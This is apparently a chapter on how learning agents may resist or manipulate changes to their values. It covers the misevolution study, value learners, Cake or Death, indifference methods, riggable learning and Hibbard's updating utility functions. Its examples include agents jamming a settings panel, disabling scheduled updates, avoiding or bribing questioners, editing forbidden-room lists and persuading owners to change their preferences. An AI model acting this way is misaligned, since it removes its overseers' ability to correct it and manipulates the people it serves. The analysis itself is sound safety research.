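An agent's own successful experience can also lead it to do things it was trained to refuse. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call such harmful changes "misevolution". They had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of real software problems three times and write down strategies that might help later. They then put those strategies in its prompt and asked it for harmful code.

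The agent refused 99.4% of the requests before it had any strategies and 54.4% afterwards. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25%. The strategies came from ordinary programming work, and the model's parameters never changed.

A second experiment used 40 invented cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose an action that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the business. In one case, a medical assistant told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Without the histories, none of the models gave an unsafe response.

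The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had given a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings.

One way to tell an ordinary error from a conflict of values is to ask whether more of the same feedback would correct the behavior. The medical assistant that treated a gunshot wound with deep breathing would probably get very bad feedback from patients, so its mistake looks like an ordinary error, though a very harmful one to learn from. The refund agent was right that refunds earn high ratings, and more ratings would only confirm this. The conflict is between what customers reward and what the shop wants.

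The coding agent is harder to classify. Its strategies came from tasks that reward working code, whether or not it could do harm, so more such tasks would probably not restore its refusals. But the agent may have failed to notice harmful requests in a prompt full of programming advice. Shao and colleagues did not test whether an equally long prompt of unrelated text would have had the same effect.

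*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, a later study released in 2026, compared different kinds of stored experience. Records of completed tasks made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. Agents whose memories contained only refusals carried out the fewest, which suggests that the content of the memory matters and that having a memory doesn't by itself make an agent less safe.

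Removing the memory restores much of these agents' safe behaviour, so their trained values are still present. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful changes in agents' memories, likewise found that attacks succeeded much less often without the accumulated memory. When experience changes the model's parameters, there is no memory to remove. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on self-generated data also became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

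Shao and colleagues also tried telling agents that their memories were for reference only and that they had to decide for themselves. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the earlier drop. In the cases with invented histories, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Storing refusals protects agents better but makes them refuse harmless requests too, and storing a mixture of refusals and completed tasks only partly solves both problems.

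## Agents that foresee a change in their values

The refund agent came to favour refunds as good ratings accumulated, without predicting that its behaviour would change. A planning agent can predict a change in its values and act before it happens, as the cleaning robot did when it jammed its settings panel. That robot treated its current utility function as final. One possible remedy is to make the agent unsure which utility function is right, so that it has a reason to find out.

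### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent of this kind and called it a value learner. It has a set of candidate utility functions and a rule that gives each one a probability in light of the agent's experience. To judge an action a, it computes

value of a = Σ P(h | a) · [ Σ P(u | h) · u(h) ]

The outer sum runs over the complete histories h that might follow, and the inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions u. P(h | a) is the probability that action a leads to history h. P(u | h) is the probability that u is the right utility function given everything that happens in h, including events after the agent chooses.

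*Value learners and wireheading*, an essay on Dewey's proposal, gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. Suppose the two places are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out where the customer is subtracts 0.1. A drone that guesses can expect 0.5. A drone that finds out first always goes to the right place and gets 0.9. But if it judged finding out first by its present 50-50 weights, either destination would be worth 0.5, so the plan would seem to be worth only 0.4. Dewey's formula gives the correct figure of 0.9 because it uses the probabilities the drone will have at the end of each history.

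The essay also points out that the inner sum depends only on the history, so it is an ordinary utility function. A value learner therefore pursues one fixed goal, and only its estimate of the right values changes. It has no reason to block new evidence just to protect its old estimate. But it can still prefer one history to another because of the values it would learn there, so it may avoid or arrange evidence.

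### Cake or Death

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the danger with an agent that can either bake one cake or kill three people. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the correct utility function scores 1 for each cake and a 50% chance that it scores 1 for each death. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which is correct, and the answer will settle the question.

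In the naive version, the agent weights the two utility functions by their probabilities at the time of choosing. If it asks, it expects to hear "cake" half the time and then bake a cake, and to hear "death" half the time and then kill three people. At its present weights, it values the cake at 0.5 and the three deaths at 1.5, so it calculates

asking = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1

If it doesn't ask, it will still be undecided when it acts. It will then kill three people, because half of 3 is more than half of 1:

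not asking = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

The agent therefore doesn't ask. Its mistake is to use its present weights to calculate the values of 0.5 and 1.5 for what it will do after asking. Once the agent has heard "cake", it will be certain that only cake matters, but the calculation counts the cake at half its value. In Armstrong's notation, the formula should contain P(C(u) | w), the probability that u is correct in a future world w. The naive agent uses P(C(u) | e, a), which depends only on its evidence so far and its action, and so is the same in every world that might follow.

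The naive agent judges its future self's decisions by its present values, which gives it a reason to resist learning. This is a form of the planning conflict that Hibbard described. With the right weights, the calculation becomes

asking = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Not asking is still worth 1.5, so the corrected agent asks.

The problem returns if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer will say "cake". Asking will then lead to one cake, worth 1. If the agent doesn't ask, its weights stay at 50-50, because in this design only hearing the answer changes them. Killing three people is then worth 1.5, so the agent kills them without asking.

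If the agent could instead bake three cakes or kill one person, asking would be worth 3 and not asking would be worth 1.5. It would then give up to 1.5 to get someone to say "cake". Armstrong lists ways a capable agent could get the answer it wants, such as asking people when they are tired, using leading questions, and bribing or threatening them.

### Conservation of expected ethics

If you are sure that tomorrow's forecast will convince you there is a 90% chance of rain, you should already believe it today. More generally, the average of the probabilities you expect to hold later must equal the probability you hold now. Armstrong applies the same rule to values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function u and every action a,

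E[ P(C(u) | a) ] = P(C(u))

where E is the average over what the agent might learn. An agent that obeys this rule and knows the answer will be "cake" must already be certain that cake is right. It will bake a cake whether it asks or not, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet.

The rule still lets the agent learn. Suppose it expects to hear "cake" with 80% probability, and so gives cake a weight of 0.8. If it doesn't ask, its best choice is the cake, worth 0.8, since three deaths are worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Asking is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so it asks.

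Armstrong then found a case that satisfies the rule but still goes wrong. The agent can make either three of an easy thing or one of a hard thing, and it will learn which is which before it acts. With its values split evenly between the two, it plans to make three of the easy thing, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it expects a reliable source to say "the moral value is the hard one", it avoids the source, because after hearing this it would make one of the hard thing, worth only 1. If it expected to hear that the easy one was right, it would be eager to listen, because its plan would then be worth 3.

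The rule allows this because cake and death are equally likely to be the hard one, so the agent's overall probability for each stays at 50%. The statement changes only the probability given a further fact. If cake is easy, for example, the probability that cake is right drops from 50% to 0. Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule to cover every fact h:

E[ P(C(u) | h, a) ] = P(C(u) | h)

If an agent knows what the source would say, it must now believe that the easy thing is wrong, even if it doesn't listen. It makes the hard thing either way, so it has no reason to avoid the source.

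This condition and the corrected formula together remove any expected gain from steering one's own values. But Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that satisfies the condition, and suspected that designers might have to limit the facts the condition covers. Such an agent also seeks information about its values only when it would improve its decisions. A designer could give the agent a preference for learning about values, but the agent might then avoid anyone whose opposing view could make it unlearn something.

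### An agent that is indifferent to the change

Armstrong also described an agent that maximises one utility function, u, until a signal switches it to another, v. The agent has no probabilities over values, and its design compensates it for the switch. He had introduced the basic idea in 2010 to stop an AI system from protecting itself against an off button.

The signal passes through a random event that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. When it gets through, the agent's utility function becomes

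v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

plus any constants left over from earlier switches. The second term takes away what the agent expects to achieve under v. The third gives it what it would have expected under u if the random event had blocked the signal.

With compensation, the robot that jammed its settings panel would leave it alone. Without compensation, it expected to clear fifteen socks from the floor if it let its owner change the rule and nineteen if it jammed the panel. With compensation, allowing the change is worth 5 − 5 + 20 = 20. The robot expects to put five socks in the basket, loses credit for those five, and gains credit for the twenty it would have pushed under the sofa in two uninterrupted sessions. Jamming the panel takes a minute and is still worth nineteen.

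Armstrong proved that such an agent maximises only u before the switch and only v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch. The agent's beliefs remain accurate, so it predicts that the switch will almost certainly happen, but it plans as if the switch won't happen.

As a result, the agent makes no preparations for its new values. Before the switch, the robot would break up the laundry basket if that helped it push one more sock under the sofa, even though it will soon need the basket. It would also put off work that it will never do. If it could clear ten socks now or eleven in the next session, but not both, it would wait, and by the next session it would no longer care about clearing the floor. Armstrong accepts that such behaviour may be undesirable but says that indifference requires it.

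The agent also has no reason to preserve the mechanism that updates its values. The robot might dismantle its settings panel for parts, or build a helper without one. It would still resist changes that its design doesn't provide for, which is useful if a stranger tries to reprogram it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, later brought together several methods of this kind. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds a slight preference for accepting updates. With every action, the agent also accepts or rejects an update. Its reward is the value the action would have had under the original goal if the agent had rejected the update, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts. With δ at 0.1, the robot would get 20.1 for starting work if it accepts its owner's change, and 20 if it rejects the change.

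The robot would not give up anything to jam the panel, because it can reject the update without losing anything, and accepting is better still. The method depends on the robot having such a way to reject updates. The robot would still break up the basket, because it ranks its actions by the original goal.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) also considers agents that learn their values while acting on them. It defines a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to candidate reward functions after every complete history. These reward functions score whole histories, so they are utility functions in the sense used here. The agent maximises the same double sum as Dewey's value learner.

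The paper's main example is a child choosing a career. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. The banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, because a banker's rewards are easier to earn. Whether asking one parent is a good way to learn depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child's belief | Type of learning process |
|---|---|
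| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent independently has a 50% chance of saying "banker" | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

A process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the average reward function that it expects to learn. With the beliefs in the last row, the child simply picks a career by picking a parent. Formally, let R_avg(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. The process is unriggable if

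Σ P(h | π) · R_avg(h)

is the same for every policy π, from any point in the agent's history onwards. This is a version of Armstrong's conservation rule. A child who thinks the parents answer independently satisfies it, because asking either one gives a 50% chance of "banker".

A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment μ, which the agent cannot choose, and the agent merely gathers evidence about μ:

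P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Parents who agree fit this definition, since asking either one reveals what both think, but parents who answer independently don't. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the environment doesn't determine the right career, because the answer depends on which parent the child asks.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't expect evidence about a fixed fact to push its beliefs in a known direction. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the converse is almost true. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward functions, and therefore the same best behaviour. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong illustrates this with a ghost that has already decided on a career and will possess whichever parent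 the child asks. The child would hear each answer with the same probability as from independent parents, but would be learning a fact about the ghost.

The two cases can lead to different choices if the child gets more information. Suppose the mother's diary makes the child 80% sure that she will say "banker", while the father's answer is still a coin toss. Asking her is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, and asking him is worth 5.5. The child asks her because of the answer she is likely to give, so the process has become riggable. The ghost's diary would equally change what the child expects from each parent.

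An unriggable process can even let an agent reverse its goal. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if its opponent wins instead. The process is unriggable because the chance that the agent will be rewarded for a White win is 50% whether or not it swaps. The agent swaps because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

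### A choice that is worse under every reward function

Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", but asking the mother now costs 1 under either reward function.

| Choice | Score under the banker function | Score under the doctor function | Function the child learns | Value to the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

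Asking the father scores 1 point higher than asking the mother under both functions. But the child scores each choice with the function it would learn from that choice. This gives 9 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father, so the child asks the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every candidate reward function. They also proved that any riggable process can lead to such a choice if someone substitutes suitable reward functions without changing the structure of the process. With the reward functions it already has, a riggable agent might never make such a choice.

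They also trained Q-learning agents on a twelve-square grid version of the example. Money was worth 10 under the banker function, a stethoscope was worth 1 under the doctor function, and every step cost 0.1. The father was one square from the start and the mother two. An agent that asked neither parent gave each function a weight of one half.

The researchers compared this agent with one that took the mother's answer as correct whether or not it asked her. The table shows the value of each agent's best policy. The third column gives the ordinary agent's own estimate, and the fourth gives the value of the same behaviour judged by the mother's answer.

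| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | Judged by the mother's answer | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father and follows the answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When the mother was sure to say "banker", the ordinary agent wasted four steps asking a question whose answer never varied. When both parents were sure to say "doctor", it avoided them, just as the agent in Cake or Death avoids its programmer. When the answers were independent, it went to the father because he was closer, although he disagreed with the mother half the time.

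### How much foresight an agent needs

A commenter on *Reward function learning*, a 2018 post by Armstrong, objected that an agent must understand its effect on people's feedback before it can exploit that effect. The commenter suggested keeping value learning separate from planning. The planner would act on the current best guess about people's values and stay open to correction, but would never forecast how its actions might change what people say.

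The grid experiment suggests that an agent can learn to avoid questions without such forecasts. Its agent used Q-learning, which does not model the future. The agent's state included its current belief about the right career, and over many episodes it learned that asking the parents led to states with lower value. The sock robot could not learn this way because its owner changed the rule only once and the robot's state held no information about its values. An agent that repeatedly goes through the same kind of update could learn to avoid it by trial and error.

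Separating learning from planning also makes it harder to decide when to ask a question. The reader proposed asking whichever question would provide the most useful information. Armstrong replied that an agent might then look for a series of questions that would lead a person to endorse something terrible. The reader answered that an agent that obeyed the conservation rule could not expect any series of questions to move its estimate in a particular direction. Armstrong pointed out that this is what "unriggable" means, so the proposal depends on the property it was supposed to replace.

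Some evidence suggests that language models prefer not to have their values changed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured how much models valued futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models valued such futures less. These were stated preferences, and the study did not find that models actively resist changes to their values.

Limited foresight can also create conflicts. No real agent can add up every possible history, so it has to approximate, for instance by looking only a certain number of steps ahead. *Value learners and wireheading* explains that such an agent disagrees with its future self, which will look further into the future. A robot that plans two hours ahead may intend to end those two hours with a flat battery. An hour from now, it will also care about the hour after that and start saving power. To protect its plan, the robot would prefer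 to stop its future self from looking beyond the original two hours. A value learner can therefore want to interfere with its own later decisions even if its rule for learning values is good.

### Deciding what counts as evidence

Dewey's value learner works only if its designers specify what counts as evidence about the right utility function, and the same is true of an uninfluenceable process. *Reward function learning* gives the example of a household robot that can ask an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash. The rule "do what the adult wants" is uninfluenceable, but so are "do the opposite of what the adult wants", "do what the infant wants" (even if the infant answers at random), and any rule under which the robot never learns anything.

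A rule for evidence can look sensible and still be riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's introduction to the 2020 paper, describes an agent facing two guards, one of whom lies. The agent must accept a guard's answer as true once it is 99% sure that guard is honest. Suppose it is 98% sure that the guard in red is honest, expects that guard to say "cake", and would find "death" much easier to achieve. It can then stop investigating and never have to accept the answer.

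A commenter on that introduction thought that the paper's mathematical approach was "most likely a dead end". In the commenter's example, an agent gets its reward when its human teacher smiles, and nothing it does can change this reward function. The learning process is unriggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Both properties stop an agent from steering which reward function it learns, but they don't ensure that the reward function is good or stop the agent from manipulating people to score well on it.

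Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent tries to work out what reward function it would have learned if it had followed some default policy, and maximises that. For example, suppose an agent must maximise whatever reward function is written on a note in an envelope an hour from now. It can rig this by writing the note itself. If it must instead maximise the reward function that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on, writing its own note achieves nothing. The comparison agent in the grid used this method, with walking straight to the mother as its default policy.

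The choice of default can decide which values the agent learns. If the researchers had made walking to the father the default, his answer would have been the correct one. The agent must also estimate what would have happened under the default, which is much harder in a house full of people than in a grid of twelve squares.

The biggest drawback of an uninfluenceable learning process is that designers have to settle most of it in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. The sock robot's owner noticed the problem only after a month and then changed the rule. With an uninfluenceable robot, the owner would have had to specify beforehand how it should interpret such a correction, including what counts as the owner giving one. In the 2018 post, Armstrong suggests that a little rigging may be acceptable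 in exchange for a process that people can still correct.

It is also unclear whether people's values are fixed facts that an agent could discover. In the discussion of that post, Armstrong notes that when an AI system asks people what they want, they may learn something about their own preferences or form new ones. There is no clear line between helping someone work out what they want and manipulating them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the AI system does. The same event can then score differently under the person's earlier and later values, and existing alignment methods may reward a system for questionable influence. If a cleaning robot persuaded its owner to stop caring about socks on the floor, the untidy room would be acceptable under the owner's new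 values but not under the old ones.

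## Hibbard's agent that must keep updating its utility function

Designers of an uninfluenceable learner have to decide in advance how it should interpret people's corrections. Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, instead proposed an agent that keeps rebuilding its utility function as it learns more about the world and as people change. The rebuilding is part of the agent's program, but the agent may have a reason to stop it.

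### Utility computed from a learned model

A programmer can write a chess program's utility function in terms of pieces and squares because they know everything about the board beforehand. An agent that must discover how its surroundings work starts without such a list of objects. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes writing the utility function as a description and letting the agent find whatever fits it. One example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to work out from experience which parts of its model of the world represent John Smith and his health.

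To do this, the agent first looks for the program q that best explains its history so far, h_m. It scores each candidate by

P(h_m | q) · 2^(−length of q)

so if two programs explain the history equally well, the shorter one wins. The agent then applies a fixed procedure to the winning program to get a utility function, which it uses to score possible futures. Since the model rarely settles exactly what state the world will be in, the score of a future h is an average over the possibilities z:

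u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

If the model gives John Smith a 70% chance of being healthy, the utility is 0.7. Hibbard originally wanted to remove an agent's reason to feed itself false observations, for instance with an imaginary device called the delusion box.

A utility function of this kind depends on the accuracy of the model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that even a good model is an approximation, because the agent has limited experience and computing power. The utility function therefore only approximates what the designers intended, and the agent should recompute it as its experience and computing power grow.

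### A reason to stop the updates

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot writes a utility function that counts socks in the laundry basket, but the robot's first model mistakes the wastepaper basket for the laundry basket. The robot can put ten socks a day in the wastepaper basket. Tonight it will rebuild its model, and it estimates from past updates a 30% chance that the new function will count socks in some other container. If it allows the update, it can expect 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17 socks over today and tomorrow, as counted by its current function. If it spends a tenth of today disabling the update, it can expect 9 + 10 = 19, so it disables the update and keeps putting socks in the wastepaper basket.

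Hibbard called this planning conflict an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. The definition requires the update, but the agent uses its current function to choose actions. If it removes the update, the function never becomes more accurate.

Keeping only the best model makes the problem worse. Dewey's value learner would give some probability to each basket and might have a reason to find out which one the owner meant. Hibbard's robot has no such doubt, so it would see any update that changed its utility function as a mistake.

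In a 2013 note, Hibbard defends model-based utility functions with the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug. The person refuses because they care about their health and family now and foresee that the drug would make them stop caring. But the same reasoning would lead an agent to refuse a change for the better, since it judges both kinds of change by its current values.

Armstrong's "motivated value selection" is one case of this inconsistency. Hibbard preferred the broader phrase because an agent that maximises utility under constraints has a similar reason to remove the constraints. Suppose a robot's program forbids any action that takes it into the nursery, but its utility function counts socks from every room. The robot collects ten socks a day and could collect twelve if it went into the nursery. Deleting the nursery from the list of forbidden rooms would take a tenth of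 a day, so the robot would collect one sock fewer that day and two more every day afterwards. The rule forbids entering the nursery but not editing the list. If the utility function itself subtracted 100 for entering the nursery, the robot would gain nothing by editing the list.

### Why a utility maximiser keeps its utility function

A theorem in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Proposition 8.1, shows that under certain conditions an agent will not choose to change its own utility function. At each step, the agent in the theorem picks an action a′ and also the policy π′ that it will follow from then on. It could pick a policy built around a different utility function. It values each policy π by

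v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

where u is its present utility function throughout. The proposition states that an agent π* that always picks the most valuable pair of action and policy will go on picking π*.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that switching to some other policy is worth strictly more than staying with π*. A policy's value is an average over what the agent might observe next, so the other policy must still be worth more after at least one possible observation. Both policies have the same history up to that point, so their utility so far is equal and cancels out. The other policy's next choice of action and policy must then be worth more than π*'s next choice. This is impossible because π* always makes the most valuable choice. In the robot's case, a successor with a different goal could not put more socks in the basket than the best possible sock collector.

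The proof assumes that the agent has enough computing power to calculate these values exactly, and that the world affects it only through its observations, so nobody can edit its program. It also assumes that the agent switches only for a strict improvement, so it stays the same if the values are tied. The original version in *Model-based Utility Functions* also requires a constant discount factor. Hibbard notes there that the result agrees with earlier work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose self-rewriting program changes its goal only if it can prove that the change is useful by its present goal.

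The theorem also applies to Dewey's value learner, which pursues one fixed goal. It doesn't cover Hibbard's own agent, because the proof considers only changes that an agent chooses for their expected utility. Hibbard's agent rebuilds its utility function on a schedule, whether or not doing so increases expected utility under its current function. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) uses this difference to explain how an agent could keep updating despite such proofs. However, the theorem's reasoning also gives the agent a motive to cancel the schedule if it can, because the best policy without the updates scores at least as well by its current function as any policy with them.

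A related difficulty is that an agent can't use its current world model to predict that a different model would predict better. It has to find the better model by looking back at what has happened. Hibbard therefore makes learning the model part of the agent's definition too, and each new model results in a new utility function.

### Learning before acting

One way to weaken the motive is to make the first utility function so accurate that later updates change little. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent explores under a temporary training function until a set time, then switches to its mature function. This switch is also an update to the utility function, and an agent that valued exploring might try to postpone it. The 2012 paper avoids this by using two agents. The first learns a model of the world without acting. The second starts acting once the model is ready, with a utility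 function computed from it.

A model learned without any actions would be poor at predicting the effects of actions, so something has to act during the first stage. Hibbard uses many simpler assistants for this, each of which talks to one person, and none of them sees enough to model society as a whole. The first-stage agent observes these conversations and everything else people do, then reports its model. Hibbard proved that this agent has no incentive to report a false model, because its score depends only on how well the model explains a history that has already happened.

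The designers decide how much experience and computing power the first stage gets. Suppose longer training cuts the chance that the sock robot's function will change tonight from 30% to 1%. Judged by its current function, the robot now loses 0.1 socks a day by allowing the update, and would still lose one sock by disabling it. A robot that plans only two days ahead will leave the update enabled. Over a longer period the small losses add up, and the robot loses fewer socks by disabling the update if its daily discount factor is above about 0.91. Hibbard recommends a discount factor close to 1, so that the agent gives proper weight to the long-term effects of its actions.

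A longer first stage also can't keep the utility function up to date with changes in people's values after training ends. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that it would be catastrophic for AI systems to keep running the world by values that people had outgrown, and compares this to being governed by the prejudices of past centuries. A later essay, *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard, 2019), describes the agent as relearning its model and people's values periodically, perhaps at every step.

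### Separating the judges from the future they judge

Hibbard thinks people can't write down their own values accurately, so the agent gets them by questioning a simulation of each person in its model. The agent simulates a possible future, asks every simulated person to rate it from 0 to 1, and averages the ratings, giving some extra weight to the least satisfied people.

If the agent asked people as they would be in that future, it could raise its score by making them easier to please. Hibbard therefore gives the utility function three inputs:

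u(h_m, h_x, h)

The agent learns its model from the history h_m. The people alive at the end of history h_x rate the history h. To rate next year, for example, the agent links two copies of its simulation. In one, today's owner explores an interactive picture of the other, which shows the house a year from now. When the agent plans, it uses the ratings of people as they are now, so it gains nothing by persuading the owner not to care about socks.

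The list of people who give ratings needs similar care. Suppose four people would rate a future at 0.9 and a fifth would rate it at 0.1, for an average of 0.74. If the agent dropped the dead from the average, the fifth person's death would raise it to 0.9. Hibbard instead counts a dead person's rating as 0, so the death would lower the average to 0.72. Another option would be to remove people from the list only after they die, without letting the agent plan for the removal. That would give it no motive to kill anyone, but it would add another built-in change that conflicts with maximising utility.

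The three inputs remove the reward for persuading people, but the original inconsistency remains. Tomorrow the agent is supposed to adopt a utility function based on the ratings of tomorrow's people. Today's function evaluates the entire future by the ratings of today's people, so the agent may score higher on it by preventing the change.

### An agent that learns from its recomputed past

Hibbard's later remedy changes how the agent evaluates its actions. Hibbard (2014), in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, starts from a different problem. An agent with limited computing power can't work out what it would do with a faster computer, because it would need the faster computer to do so. The proposed agent therefore learns the value of actions from what followed them in the past. At time t, it goes back to every earlier step i and computes

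value of step i = [ Σ γ^(j−i) · u(h_j) ] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

where j runs from i to t. The division makes up for the fact that recent steps have had less time to show results. If utility is a steady 0.6 and γ is 0.9, the value is 6 whether the agent has seen two steps of consequences or two hundred. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns this into a weighted average of the utilities, here 0.6.

The agent lists these values beside its actions and looks for the program that best explains the list. It uses that program to predict the value of each possible next action, then takes the one with the highest predicted value. Hibbard calls this a self-modelling agent because it learns a model of its own calculations. It doesn't need to forecast its future design, and it can learn from experience how much an upgrade is worth. Chess programs are a precedent, since their results at different search depths show roughly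 how much stronger a deeper search would make them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds a stage in which designers force the agent to try upgrades, and expose it to damage, before letting it choose for itself.

The agent computes utility from its world model, but in the 2014 design that model also has to explain the utility values, so each depends on the other. Hibbard avoids this circularity by computing utility with the model from an earlier step.

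The self-modelling agent rescores stored steps and learns from them, as the simulated robots do when they relabel their buffers. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that this can remove the inconsistency. If the stored values reflect a utility function that has changed over time, a program that explains them has to include the changes. The agent then learns the procedure that updates its values rather than any one version of them, and its choices no longer have to conflict with the updates.

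### Whose values should judge the past

For this to work, designers have to decide which people should judge each past step. They could have people as they are at the latest update judge every step, much as PEBBLE relabels its whole buffer with the newest reward model. Every value in the list then comes from the same judges, so the list doesn't show that people change, and the agent can't learn that changing people leads to higher values. But the agent also learns to predict values as if the judges will stay the same, although its definition will soon replace them. This recreates the inconsistency, and the agent may try to prevent the replacement. PEBBLE's robots avoid this only because they don't plan around their next reward model.

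Alternatively, the people living just before each step could judge that step and what followed. The list then shows how values have changed, as Hibbard's argument requires. But suppose the robot persuades its owner to stop caring about socks on the floor. The owner from before the persuasion gives that step 0.4, and the owner from afterwards gives the following steps 0.9. Hibbard warns that this rise gives the agent an incentive to change people.

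This second option also leaves outdated labels in the list, such as labels from when the owner preferred fast vacuuming. Averaging them with newer ones would hide the change, so the agent has to recognise the trend. That may be difficult, since adding dates to the comparisons didn't help Son and colleagues' language model.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a similar dilemma with the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would initially rate the first step of this at −100, but once converted he rates each further step at 100. If the system maximises Bob's ratings at the time of each step, it converts him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. If it maximises his initial ratings, it leaves him alone. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system starts, maximising his initial ratings will keep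 him believing in them.

### The δ test

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, chooses the second option and adds a test to remove the reward for changing people. For each past action, the agent compares two values of the events that followed:

δ(n) = value judged by people at a later time n − value judged by people just before the action

Both values are based on the same events and world model, so any difference between them must come from the judges. For the persuasion, δ is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Because δ is positive, the agent replaces the action's value of 0.4 with 0, the lowest possible. If the later owner had judged the same events at 0.4 or less, the action would have kept its value.

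An action has many later judges, one for each step since, and Hibbard offers three conditions for combining their verdicts. Designers have to choose one:

1. No δ is above 0.
2. The sum of all the δs is not above 0.
3. The sum of k · δ is not above 0, where k is the number of steps from just before the action to the judge.

The third condition gives later judges more weight. It holds when the straight line from zero that best fits the δs doesn't slope upwards. The table applies the conditions to four invented cases, each with three later judges.

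| What happens to the owner | δ for the three judges | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes slightly harder to please | 0, −0.1, −0.1 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Is persuaded for good | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Is enthusiastic at first, then regrets it | 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Is annoyed at first, then won over | −0.3, −0.1, 0.2 | Fails | Passes | Fails |

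The last case resembles an advertising campaign that irritates people until they start to like the product. The second condition allows such a campaign because the early irritation outweighs the later success.

### Harmless changes and missed ones

The test can penalize an agent for helping people. Suppose the robot teaches its owner to play the piano. The owner would have rated evenings of practice at 0.4 before the lessons, but rates them at 0.9 after learning to enjoy music. These ratings are the same as in the persuasion case, so the lessons also get 0. If the robot could instead break the piano, which the owner would rate at 0.1 both before and after, the robot would learn to prefer breaking the piano to giving lessons.

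*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* makes a related point about Bob. The system's influence can seem desirable if a different story is attached to the same numbers, so it may not be possible to tell from the numbers alone which kind of influence is acceptable. Hibbard hopes that advanced AI will reduce poverty and improve education, and expects both to change people's values. If better-educated people looked back more favourably on the events that followed, the test would give the agent's help a value of 0.

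The test also doesn't check whether the action caused the change. Suppose the owner has a baby and becomes much more relaxed about untidy rooms. The owner may then rate the past month more highly than they did at the time. Under the first condition, every cleaning action in that month could get 0, and the robot couldn't tell the good ones from the bad. An owner who became fussier wouldn't cause this problem, because all the δs would be negative.

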